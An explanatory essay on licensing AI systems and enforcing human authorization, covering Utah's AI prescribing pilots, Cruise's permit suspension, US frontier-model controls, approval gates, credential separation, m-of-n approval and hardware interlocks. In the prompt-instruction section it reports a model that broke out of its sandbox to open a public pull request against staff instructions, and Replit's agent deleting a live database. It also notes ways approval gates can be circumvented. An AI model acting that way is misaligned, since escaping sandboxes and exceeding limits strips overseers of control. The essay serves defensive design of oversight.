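A licence for an AI system sets out what one product may do, such as renew prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs, while a professional licence determines who may approve its decisions. Doctors need a licence to prescribe, so a medical board can check their training beforehand and revoke the licence if they approve prescriptions carelessly. California's SB 947 requires no such licence, so an employer may appoint anyone to corroborate a dismissal. A licence doesn't guarantee attention, though, and a doctor who can recognise a dangerous prescription may still skim it after reviewing dozens that afternoon.

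Governments can also intervene before anyone builds an application, by licensing hardware or the release of a model. The US requires export licences for many advanced AI chips, and in 2026 it used export controls on AI models too. Each licensing decision affects every later use of the chip or model, but the officials who make it know little about what those uses will be. The decision can also come too late. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can then run it, and no authority can recall it. If people can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the authority can still order the developer to switch it off.

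### Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah

Utah normally requires a state licence to practise medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the commerce department, can sign an agreement that relaxes such a rule for one company and one product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement, which lasts up to twelve months and can be extended twice, by up to twelve months each time. The office can end it at any time and for any reason.

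The office insists that an agreement does not license an AI company to practise medicine. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said the state's first prescribing pilot amounted to "giving something that is not human a medical license" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Bressman is right in the sense of "licence" used here, because the agreement is a revocable permission to operate.

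Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot under such an agreement on 5 October 2026. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face. The software analyses the images and recommends a treatment.

The agreement limits the software to treating mild and moderate acne with creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order oral drugs, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The software must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. These limits hold even if the supervising doctors are tired or in a hurry, although the pregnancy rule depends on patients answering correctly.

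Doctors supervise the prescriptions in stages:

| Stage | Physicians' part | If no physician acts |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | The patient gets no prescription |
| Up to about the 500th patient | Physicians review prescriptions after the fact | The patient already has the drug |
| Later patients | Physicians check a sample | Most prescriptions go unreviewed |

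Prior authorization therefore ends after the hundredth patient. A doctor who finds a mistake in the second stage can stop the treatment, but the patient may have been using the cream for days. That is usually tolerable for a skin cream, but the office says it demands stronger evidence for riskier uses and is more reluctant to test uses where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

Accounts of the later stages differ. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage covers about the next 500 patients, so it would end nearer the 600th. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports a weekly sample for the last stage, but the state's published rules for such pilots require a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases.

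The same rules let a company apply for the second stage only after the software and the physicians have agreed in at least 95% of cases, with no missed exclusions, "across hundreds of cases". This seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 patients. A fault that harms one patient in a thousand has about a 90% chance of harming none of the first hundred. Fadul says Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could have exposed such a fault if someone had established the right answer for each.

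Another weakness of the 95% rule is that rubber-stamping would help the company qualify for less supervision, because a doctor who approves everything without reading it agrees with the software every time. Requiring two physicians to review each case independently makes this less likely, as does counting missed exclusions separately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* also calls for companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside how often human reviewers disagree with each other. That comparison is useful because two dermatologists may well choose different creams, but it would not reveal a careless reviewer. Mixing in a few prescriptions known to be wrong, much as the EDPS recommends, would reveal one.

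The permit can also return to an earlier stage. A company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians must then approve every prescription again. This protects patients only if somebody notices the event and the company still has enough doctors. Two physicians who could handle the first hundred patients might not keep up once the software treats thousands.

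Even in the last stage, each prescription goes out under the licence of a physician who may never have seen it. That physician could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but the state has tried to keep some of the liability with Nolla. The company must have insurance or funds to cover harm the AI causes and may not broadly disclaim responsibility in its terms of use. The pilot's first quarterly report would not be due until January 2027, so it is too early for results.

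### Utah's renewal pilot

In an older pilot in Utah, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. The task is narrower than Nolla's, because the software is not allowed to start a treatment or change a dose, but it covers many more drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191, including psychiatric drugs and birth control.

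In the state's released results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. So in every 100 requests, physicians disagreed with six or seven renewals that the software would have sent to a pharmacy on its own. That 91% is below the 95% that the state now requires of pilots like Nolla's, although Doctronic's agreement has its own benchmarks.

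Whether a 9% disagreement rate is too high depends on how serious the disagreements are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that none posed more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". However, Doctronic supplied those ratings, the reviewing physicians work for the company, and the sample was small. An independent review has since begun.

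The office had received no reports of serious incidents. Because a physician was approving every renewal at the time, this is reassuring about the software and the doctors together, but it is little evidence of how the software would do alone. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

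Utah has since tightened this permit. Doctronic could originally apply to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of drugs, so blood pressure renewals no longer count towards antidepressants. The state also removed the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from the list. Once a group passes, physicians review its next renewals only after they are issued. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the original plan called for 1,000 such reviews, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes random checks of about 10% as the final stage.

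In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) declined, pointing out that a physician still reviewed every refill. That was a fair answer for the first stage, but the board also disputed who should decide when that stage ends. According to Hooper Lundy, a law firm, the board considers itself best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, sees expertise differently, and told Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time", meaning the lines between professions.

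Both kinds of expertise matter, and the board has since formed a working group that reviews proposals. Boyd told KSL that the group's members helped develop Nolla's pilot. The office has also looked into whether Doctronic's software should need access to patients' health records, which would give the software, and any doctor checking it, a source other than the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information that clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

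Federal law is a further uncertainty. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal and state laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene. Utah cannot waive federal law, so its pilots depend partly on the agency keeping to that position.

### California withdraws Cruise's permits

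A permit system is only as strong as the authority's power to withdraw permits, which California used in 2023. Driverless taxi companies there need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. That August the commission authorised Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo to run driverless taxis in San Francisco, KQED reported. The city had asked for something closer to Utah's stages. It wanted the commission to set safety requirements first and let the fleets grow incrementally, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

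On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. No human veto could have prevented this, because the car started the manoeuvre within seconds. For actions this fast, the state can only decide beforehand whether to allow the car on the road, and afterwards whether to let it stay there.

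The California DMV could not make the second decision without knowing what the car had done. In its order suspending Cruise, the department said that the company "failed to disclose" the pullover manoeuvre at a meeting on 3 October, and that this hindered its evaluation of the cars' safety. It learned of the manoeuvre from another government agency. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown officials the complete video several times at that meeting, but the highway patrol supported the DMV's account. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging.

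On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise soon halted its driverless cars across the United States. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and a month later General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

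With one order, the DMV took Cruise's whole fleet off the road without affecting Waymo. But the suspension came 22 days after the crash, and for much of that time Cruise knew more about the crash than the DMV did. A permit that required companies to send complete recordings of every injury crash would have made the DMV less dependent on what Cruise chose to say in a meeting.

Utah relies on monthly company reports too. Boyd told KSL that companies "just submit to us things like the number of patients that they've served", along with any outcomes they have observed. The office also has a legal duty to audit companies, and outside auditors are to examine records of the AI's decisions. It is hard to say whether these auditors would find something a company had left out until one of them has tried.

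### A licence for frontier models in all but name

The US government's control over new AI models in 2026 resembles licensing, although no law requires a licence. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Claude Fable 5. They did not return until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but its effect was broader because Anthropic had to take both models off the market.

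Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare, that all this amounts to a de facto licensing system. The case is strong, because a developer that has just watched a competitor lose two products is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional. People with quite different views of regulation agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name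 only".

The Trump administration's AI testing framework lacks the published rules of an ordinary licence. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. It was still refusing to release information in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. They also can't tell whether it fails closed, that is, whether a developer is expected to wait to release a model if officials haven't finished their tests after 30 days.

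The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not have created a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) sees the order as a useful base to build on but regrets that it is not mandatory. A statute would bind the government as well as the companies, because officials would have to apply the same written test to each company.

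### Waiting for approval or going to court

Anthropic has been promoting a different arrangement. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had circulated in Congress. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require model evaluators to hold a licence, and it would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

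An approval rule blocks a model's release until officials agree, while Anthropic's bill allows the release unless officials object and win in court. This is the earlier distinction between authorization and interruption, with a government agency in place of the officer and a judge above the agency. If the agency is short of staff or slow to understand a new model, an approval rule delays the release, but the bill allows it to go ahead.

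The burden of proof matters as much as the timing. Developers know their own models best, and an approval rule gives them a reason to share what they know because they need the agency's consent. Under the bill, the government would have to assemble the case itself. Officials who suspect that a model could help people build biological weapons might not be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent until someone has tried to use it that way. If the developer has also published the weights, winning in court a month later would achieve little.

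Under the bill, unlike in the June action, a judge would hear both sides and apply a written standard, and a company could appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action "arbitrary" and suggests that the administration may have acted partly to punish Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of Claude. This is unproven, but without published reasons the government can't easily refute it. An approval rule could include similar protections, such as a deadline, written reasons and a quick appeal. American courts have long required prompt decisions and judicial review when officials license films. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should carry free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

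### What licensing gains and costs

The main attraction of licensing is that it requires few decisions. Utah's FAQ lists five companies with clinical pilots. An applicant submits a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, and the office tests the product and consults outside clinicians before it signs. Nobody could review each acne prescription that thoroughly. An agency can also hire specialists whom a small clinic could not afford, and it can stop a system everywhere at once, as the DMV did. But a wrong licensing decision affects every patient or passenger, not only the patients of one careless doctor. A licence may also mean little if the developer has replaced the model since the tests.

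Delay is the most obvious drawback. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that his office wanted to spare innovators from "waiting years and years for the government to figure itself out". Delay also hurts patients who can't get an appointment. For frontier models, RANE warns that restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors. Staged permits reduce the delay by letting a product start under close supervision, but they also create pressure to relax that supervision. Fadul already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control.

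An authority that works closely with companies may come to share their interests. Utah's office must by law foster innovation as well as protect the public. The terms it negotiates with each applicant can include capped penalties and time to fix violations without punishment. The office says it has no financial interest in any company, and nothing in the record suggests otherwise. The medical board's complaint is still a warning, because the people most likely to object entered the process late.

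Governments that can refuse a licence are also tempted to ask for more than safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a White House that vets models before release could extract concessions from developers, who earn nothing from a model until it is approved. Far more money depends on a decision to license a model than on one to license an acne app, so the temptation is greater.

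The evidence comes from very few cases. The Cruise case shows that a regulator can withdraw a permit quickly and keep it withdrawn, but the woman was injured while the permits were in force, and nobody can say how many crashes the permit system prevented. The federal interventions show that the government can hold back a model, but without published criteria nobody can judge whether it held back the right ones. Utah's pilots come closest to a test of staging, but they cover only willing companies and fairly low-risk drugs, and most of the data so far comes from one company.

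Utah could learn more from its staged pilots with little extra work. When a pilot qualifies for its second stage, the office could have physicians approve a random half of the prescriptions beforehand and review the other half afterwards. Comparing harm between the two groups of patients would show how much protection is lost when physicians no longer approve prescriptions beforehand.

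## How systems enforce human authorization

In the first stage of Nolla's pilot, two physicians must approve every prescription. The rule protects patients only if the software cannot send a prescription to a pharmacy without their approval. Engineers can ensure this in several ways, which differ mainly in what it takes to bypass them. The weakest is a written instruction that an agent can ignore, while bypassing the strongest requires someone to open a machine and change its wiring. All of these methods can make an approver's refusal effective, but none improves her judgment, so careless approvals still go through.

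### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest method is to write the rule into the agent's prompt, the text that gives the model its task and instructions. For example, a company might add "Ask the payments officer before sending money", and a capable model will usually comply. But this method relies on the model to apply the rule correctly. If the model misinterprets the rule, loses track of it during a long task or follows a conflicting instruction from elsewhere, no other check stops the payment.

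OpenAI has described a conflict of this kind. Its staff told a model working on NanoGPT, a public project for training small language models, to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The project's instructions tell participants to submit results as a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can see on the website GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, but within an hour it found a vulnerability and opened the pull request. Earlier, less persistent models gave up on that step. Anyone who had watched only those models might have thought the staff's instruction was keeping the results private, when the sandbox was.

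A prompt instruction can't guarantee human authorization, because it works only if the model understands and obeys it. Replit's coding agent failed to do this when it deleted a live database in 2025. Companies should still write such instructions, because they reduce how often a stronger barrier has to stop the agent.

### Software gates

To move money or delete a file, a model must write a request to use a tool, which ordinary software then carries out. A software gate holds certain requests until a person answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such a gate, and the surrounding program enforces it, not the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, prompt instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not change what the program allows.

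Claude Code's standing rules allow an action, deny it or make the program ask a person. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. So if an administrator blocks every command for a cloud service, a developer cannot permit one of them with a narrower allow rule. In manual mode, the program also asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

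Reviewers often want to change a request rather than accept or reject it. In Claude Code, a person can attach a comment to either answer. The model receives a comment on a refusal as the reason for it and takes that into account as it continues. If the person approves, the model sees the comment only after the action has run, so "Yes, but leave out the customer files" comes too late. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, describes an arrangement called return of control, in which the agent passes the complete request to the deploying company's own application. That application can show the request to a person, change its parameters or reject it.

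An approval gate stops only the requests that match its rules. Claude Code's rules match the text of a command, so they can miss a differently written command that runs the same program. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". For firmer limits, it recommends a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network regardless of how the command is written.

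Companies also have to decide which requests need a person's approval. If a language model sorts requests by risk, text in a forged invoice could lead it to classify the payment as routine. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to determine the final decision, with a model's opinion as an optional input. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one rule engine of this kind for a whole company. The engine runs separately from the agents' reasoning and returns a decision together with any obligations, such as obtaining a person's approval. UPA is a proposal from employees of a company called SuperAgentX AI, not evidence that such engines stop harmful actions.

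Fixed rules can miss harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI notes that many safety controls for AI assistants apply to individual actions, and its long-running models have led it to look at whole sequences of actions. If a company requires approval for payments above $10,000, ten payments of $5,000 to the same supplier will go through without approval unless the system also checks their total.

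The people who use an approval gate can also weaken it. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program normally saves that permission for later sessions anywhere in the same project. Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, and bypass mode skips the permission prompts. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage, and administrators can disable both modes centrally. If they leave that choice to each developer, approval isn't mandatory. AWS accepts lasting permissions for routine operations, but only if each one covers a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it.

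A software gate holds every request that reaches it and matches a rule requiring human approval. This keeps dangerous actions under human control only if the rules cover them, the agent has no other route to them, and neither the agent nor a hurried user can change the settings.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent gains less by bypassing an approval gate if it doesn't hold the credentials needed to act. For example, a bank accepts a payment order only with a valid credential, such as a password, cryptographic key or temporary access token. If the credential is on the agent's own computer, only the gate prevents the agent from using it. If a separate service holds the credential and uses it only for approved orders, an agent that bypasses the gate still cannot make a payment.

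In one of the designs in the AWS guidance, the workflow pauses and issues a token that identifies the waiting step. An approval application receives the token, shows the decision to a reviewer, and then sends the workflow a message to continue or stop. The application holds the credentials for sending that message, so the reviewer never handles them. The company should protect the bank credential in the same way, since an agent that can log in to the bank could act there without waiting for approval.

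*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with a different arrangement, which scientists use to run AI agents on shared research computers. At the start of each session, the system issues the user a new token for submitting computing jobs. The agents run under the user's identity and token, so the computing centre can trace every job to a person and an agent cannot exceed that person's rights. The system also asks users to approve actions that change something, but because the agents already have the token, this approval depends on a software gate. The arrangement suits a scientist who is already allowed to run the job. A payments agent needs tighter limits, because a single transfer within its user's rights could empty an account.

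Security engineers call the underlying principle least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it first among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Under this principle, the payments agent would be allowed to read invoices and draft orders but not to send money.

External credentials prevent the agent from making the payment through the protected account unless the service releases it. This protection works only if no usable copy of the credential remains in an old configuration file or a colleague's account, and if the agent cannot take over the service. External credentials also do not determine which payment the officer's approval covers.

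### A $50,000 payment, step by step

Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), who work for a Chinese security company, address that problem in *From Intent to Execution Grant* by specifying how a system should turn a decision about one proposed action into permission to carry it out. This is difficult because an agent builds an action in stages. A person may approve a plan to "pay the outstanding invoice", and the amount or the account number may change before the bank receives the order.

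Suppose the agent proposes at 10:00 to pay $50,000 to a machine parts supplier. The order must state the amount, currency, recipient's account, invoice number and source account. Under the specification, an order with a blank field is not ready for a decision. Software then converts the order to a standard form, so that "$50,000" and "50000.00 USD" become the same text, and calculates a hash of that text. A hash is a short string that identifies the text, because in practice any change to the text produces a different hash.

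The approval service, not the agent, prepares the officer's screen. It shows the exact order next to the original invoice and the account number from the supplier register. AWS recommends that reviewers also see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, although the reasoning is not independent information. The order on the screen must be the one the service will execute. At the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, the order shown for approval differed from the one executed.

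At 10:20 the officer approves the order, and the service attaches her approval to the order's fingerprint. Wu and colleagues distinguish this approval from the permission to act on it, which the service issues next as a grant. The grant permits one execution of this order until, say, 11:00. It ends when the system uses it, when it expires or when someone revokes it, and nobody can reactivate it.

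Just before sending the money, the payment service calculates the fingerprint again and compares it with the approved one. It also checks that the grant is still valid and that circumstances haven't changed, because the company may have suspended the supplier at 10:22. Then it marks the grant as used and releases the payment in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrived together, the service could find the grant unused both times and pay the supplier $100,000.

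Wu and colleagues tested this last part with a small program for transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant produced exactly one successful transfer. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it, and every trial ended in a permitted state. The program also gave the specified result in all 49 other checks, some of which altered the order. It kept its grants in memory and was not connected to a bank. The tests show that engineers can implement the rules, but not how well the design would withstand an attacker or a network failure.

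After the payment, the system writes a log entry. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and when the reviewer received and answered the request. Those times can reveal hasty approvals. The agent should not be able to edit the log. The log should also record the bank's response separately from the approval, because a used grant does not prove that the money arrived.

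Suppose that at 10:23 the agent finds freight charges and raises the amount to $58,000. The approval is tied to the fingerprint, so the changed order no longer matches and the officer must decide again. If the approval were tied to the invoice number, the company would pay $8,000 that nobody had approved. The officer must also decide again if the amount falls to $49,000, because letting small changes through would require a rule about which changes are harmless, and software would apply that rule without her. The basic specification therefore allows no approved ranges. A company that wants them can ask the officer to approve "up to $50,000" explicitly, as long as her screen shows those words.

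If the officer does not answer by the deadline, the service can alert a second officer, and if nobody answers, it must block the payment. Paying by default would let the agent, or a fraudster who sent it a false invoice, get a payment through by submitting it when nobody is available to review it. Blocking usually costs little. At 8% annual interest, a three-day delay on $50,000 costs about $33. If a fraudulent payment means losing the full amount, paying by default would be cheaper only if fewer than about one in 1,500 unanswered orders were fraudulent. AWS also recommends blocking in most cases. The calculation is different where doing nothing is dangerous, as in Bainbridge's flight example.

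Missing evidence should block the payment too. Wu and colleagues label each required piece of evidence, such as a delivery note, as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. Only valid evidence counts towards approval. The other labels help staff fix the problem, because a lost delivery note needs a different response from two notes that contradict each other.

The procedure guarantees that the service executes only the order the officer approved, and only once. This guarantee depends on assumptions that Wu and colleagues state explicitly. Evidence that the system classifies as valid may still be false, the officer may have misunderstood the invoice, and another payment route may not require a grant.

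### Two-person rules and m-of-n approval

A single approver remains a single point of failure, because she may be dishonest or a thief may have her password. Under a two-person rule, the service issues the grant only after two authorized people have approved the same fingerprint. The general form, m-of-n approval, requires approval from any *m* of *n* authorized people. A two-person rule with exactly two authorized approvers is 2-of-2.

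A larger *m* makes fraud harder, because a thief must obtain more credentials or recruit more insiders. It also makes the system easier to block, since *n* − *m* + 1 absent approvers are enough to stop every payment. If each person is available with probability *p*, independently of the others, enough approvers are available with probability

Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = *m* to *n*,

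where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If each approver is available 90% of the time, the results are:

| Rule | Enough approvers available | Absences that block a payment | Insiders needed for fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 1 | 2 |
| 2-of-3 | 97% | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 99% | 3 | 3 |

Requiring two approvers instead of one lowers availability from 90% to 81%. Adding a third person as a substitute, while still requiring two approvals, raises it to 97%. The real figures will be worse if the approvers share a holiday or an office network. Each additional approver also gives fraudsters another person to target, and may make the same mistakes as the first.

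The simplest implementation is a program that counts approvals, but anyone who controls the program can fake the count. Cryptography can remove this weakness. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret key into *n* shares so that any *m* of them can reconstruct it. For *m* = 2 the method uses a straight line. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each officer receives one other point on the line. Any two officers can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line can be drawn from it to any height on the axis. For a larger *m*, the method uses a curve that takes *m* points to determine. The reconstructed key is briefly in one place, where a thief could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting each officer produce part of the signature the bank requires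 without anyone assembling the key.

Companies also need separation of duties, because having several approvers does not make them independent. Separation of duties means that no one person controls conflicting steps of a process. The employee who enters a supplier's bank details should not approve payments to that supplier, and the developer who maintains the approval gate should do neither. AI agents can blur these roles. If an employee tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves the agent's request, the same person has requested and approved the payment, although the log lists two participants. AWS recommends one approval design for when the agent's user is also the approver and another for when the company needs a separate reviewer.

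The people who adjust the rules should not be able to remove a required approver. In the specification by Wu and colleagues, a company has a root policy and an operational policy. If the root policy requires two approvals above $25,000, a department can use its operational policy to require a third but cannot reduce the number to one.

An m-of-n rule prevents fewer than *m* people from authorizing an action, provided that each person controls their own credential and no single manager has an emergency override. Many organisations need such an override because approvers may be ill when a deadline can't be moved. A safer override immediately alerts the other approvers and requires someone to review the action the next day.

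### Permissive action links

Nuclear weapons have long posed the same problem of separating physical control of a weapon from the authority to use it. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, and members of Congress who inspected them found that some were protected by little more than an American guard. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links (code-operated locks) for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

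A permissive action link keeps a crew from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by people elsewhere. Designers built later links into the weapon itself so that a thief could not simply remove them, and some links disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. These protections do not depend on the goodwill of the person holding the weapon, whereas a two-person rule fails if both people agree to break it. A company uses the same separation when it lets an AI agent draft payments but keeps the bank credential in another service.

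A permissive action link stops a weapon from working for anyone who lacks the code, as long as nobody can defeat the device. This protection depends on commanders choosing a code that is hard to guess and keeping it secret. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The US Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the command considered a delayed launch more dangerous than an unauthorized one, and kept the locks in place with a code that offered little protection.

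Britain openly accepted the risk of an unauthorized launch by letting its missile submarine crews fire without a code from shore. An attack might kill everyone able to send the code, and a submarine that could not fire without it would then deter nobody. A company faces a much milder version of this choice when it decides whether payments should stop if the approval service fails, since most payments can wait.

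The comparison with AI agents is also limited because officers almost never use a launch code in earnest, so the procedures around it can require many people and constant drills. A payments officer who handled every invoice this way could process only a few a day. These procedures suit the few actions that an organisation hopes never to take, such as deleting all its backups.

### Interlocks on a robot cell

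A permissive action link is an interlock that opens with a code. Factories use interlocks that respond to a physical state. In a typical robot cell, a welding robot works inside a fence with one gate, and a worker has to go in to clear a jammed part.

A sensor on the gate sends signals through two separate circuits to a safety controller, a small computer used only to protect people. Both circuits carry current while the gate is closed. When the worker opens the gate, the current stops, and the controller opens two switches wired in series that supply power to the robot's motors. Either switch can cut the power if the other sticks closed. Brakes then hold the arm in place. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so the controller stops the robot just as it would for an open gate. Some robots need to brake under power for a moment before the switches open, because an arm with a heavy load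 could otherwise swing.

The gate must be far enough away for the robot to stop before the worker arrives. Safety engineers calculate the distance as *S* = *KT* + *C*, where *K* is the speed of the approaching person, *T* is the total time the system needs to stop, and *C* is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor responds. They usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a system that stops in half a second needs 0.8 metres plus the allowance. If a heavier tool doubles the stopping time, the existing gate is too close, even though every component still works.

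After the gate in a robot's safety fence is closed, someone has to press a reset button outside the fence, where they can see the whole cell, before the robot can restart. The button creates a human veto point because a person must decide that nobody is inside, whereas the gate sensor only detects that the gate is closed. When technicians have to teach the robot from inside the fence, they hold a switch that permits slow movement only in its middle position. The robot stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright.

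The safety controller has its own hardware and program and does not depend on the main control software. That separation matters more if an AI model plans the robot's movements, because nobody can test every command the model might produce. A wrong command cannot move a motor that has no power. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, relied on software instead of such independent hardware.

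The interlock guarantees, within the limits of its tested reliability, that the motors have no power while the gate is open. This guarantee depends on the fence having no gap, technicians testing the sensor, and workers leaving it alone. The last condition often fails. In a 2006 study, the federation of German accident insurers estimated that people permanently or temporarily defeat more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines. They often do so because the device slows them down or makes the machine awkward to set up, so a convenient interlock is likely to stay in use longer.

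An interlock of this kind also needs a condition that a sensor can detect, such as whether a gate is open. No sensor can detect whether an invoice is genuine. For office work, the closest equivalent is a separate device that holds the officer's key, displays the payment and signs it only when she presses a button. Malicious software on her computer can send the device a false order but cannot press the button to sign it.

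### Licences built into AI chips

Some researchers want to put an interlock inside the chips that train and run AI models. In a 2024 design for "offline licensing", James Petrie proposed that an AI chip should need a licence from a regulator to work. The chip's firmware, its basic software, would verify the regulator's cryptographic signature and count how much of the licence the chip had used. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop until the owner obtained another. The owner could deliver the licence as a file, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

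Chip licensing would be a human veto point if an official decided on each licence, and it would fail closed. It would also constrain an AI developer that ignored every other rule, as long as the developer depended on licensed chips. But the chip could measure only the amount of computation, so before issuing a licence the regulator would need another way to find out whether a company was training a medical model or one for designing weapons.

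Petrie argued that manufacturers might be able to add a basic version to existing chips through a firmware update, because public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, found that much of the required technology was already in wide use. Using it to enforce a regulator's decisions is still a proposal. AI chips on sale do not need a government signature to run, and they do not check for the American export licences described earlier, which are legal documents. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. That could reveal smuggling, but it would not by itself switch a chip off.

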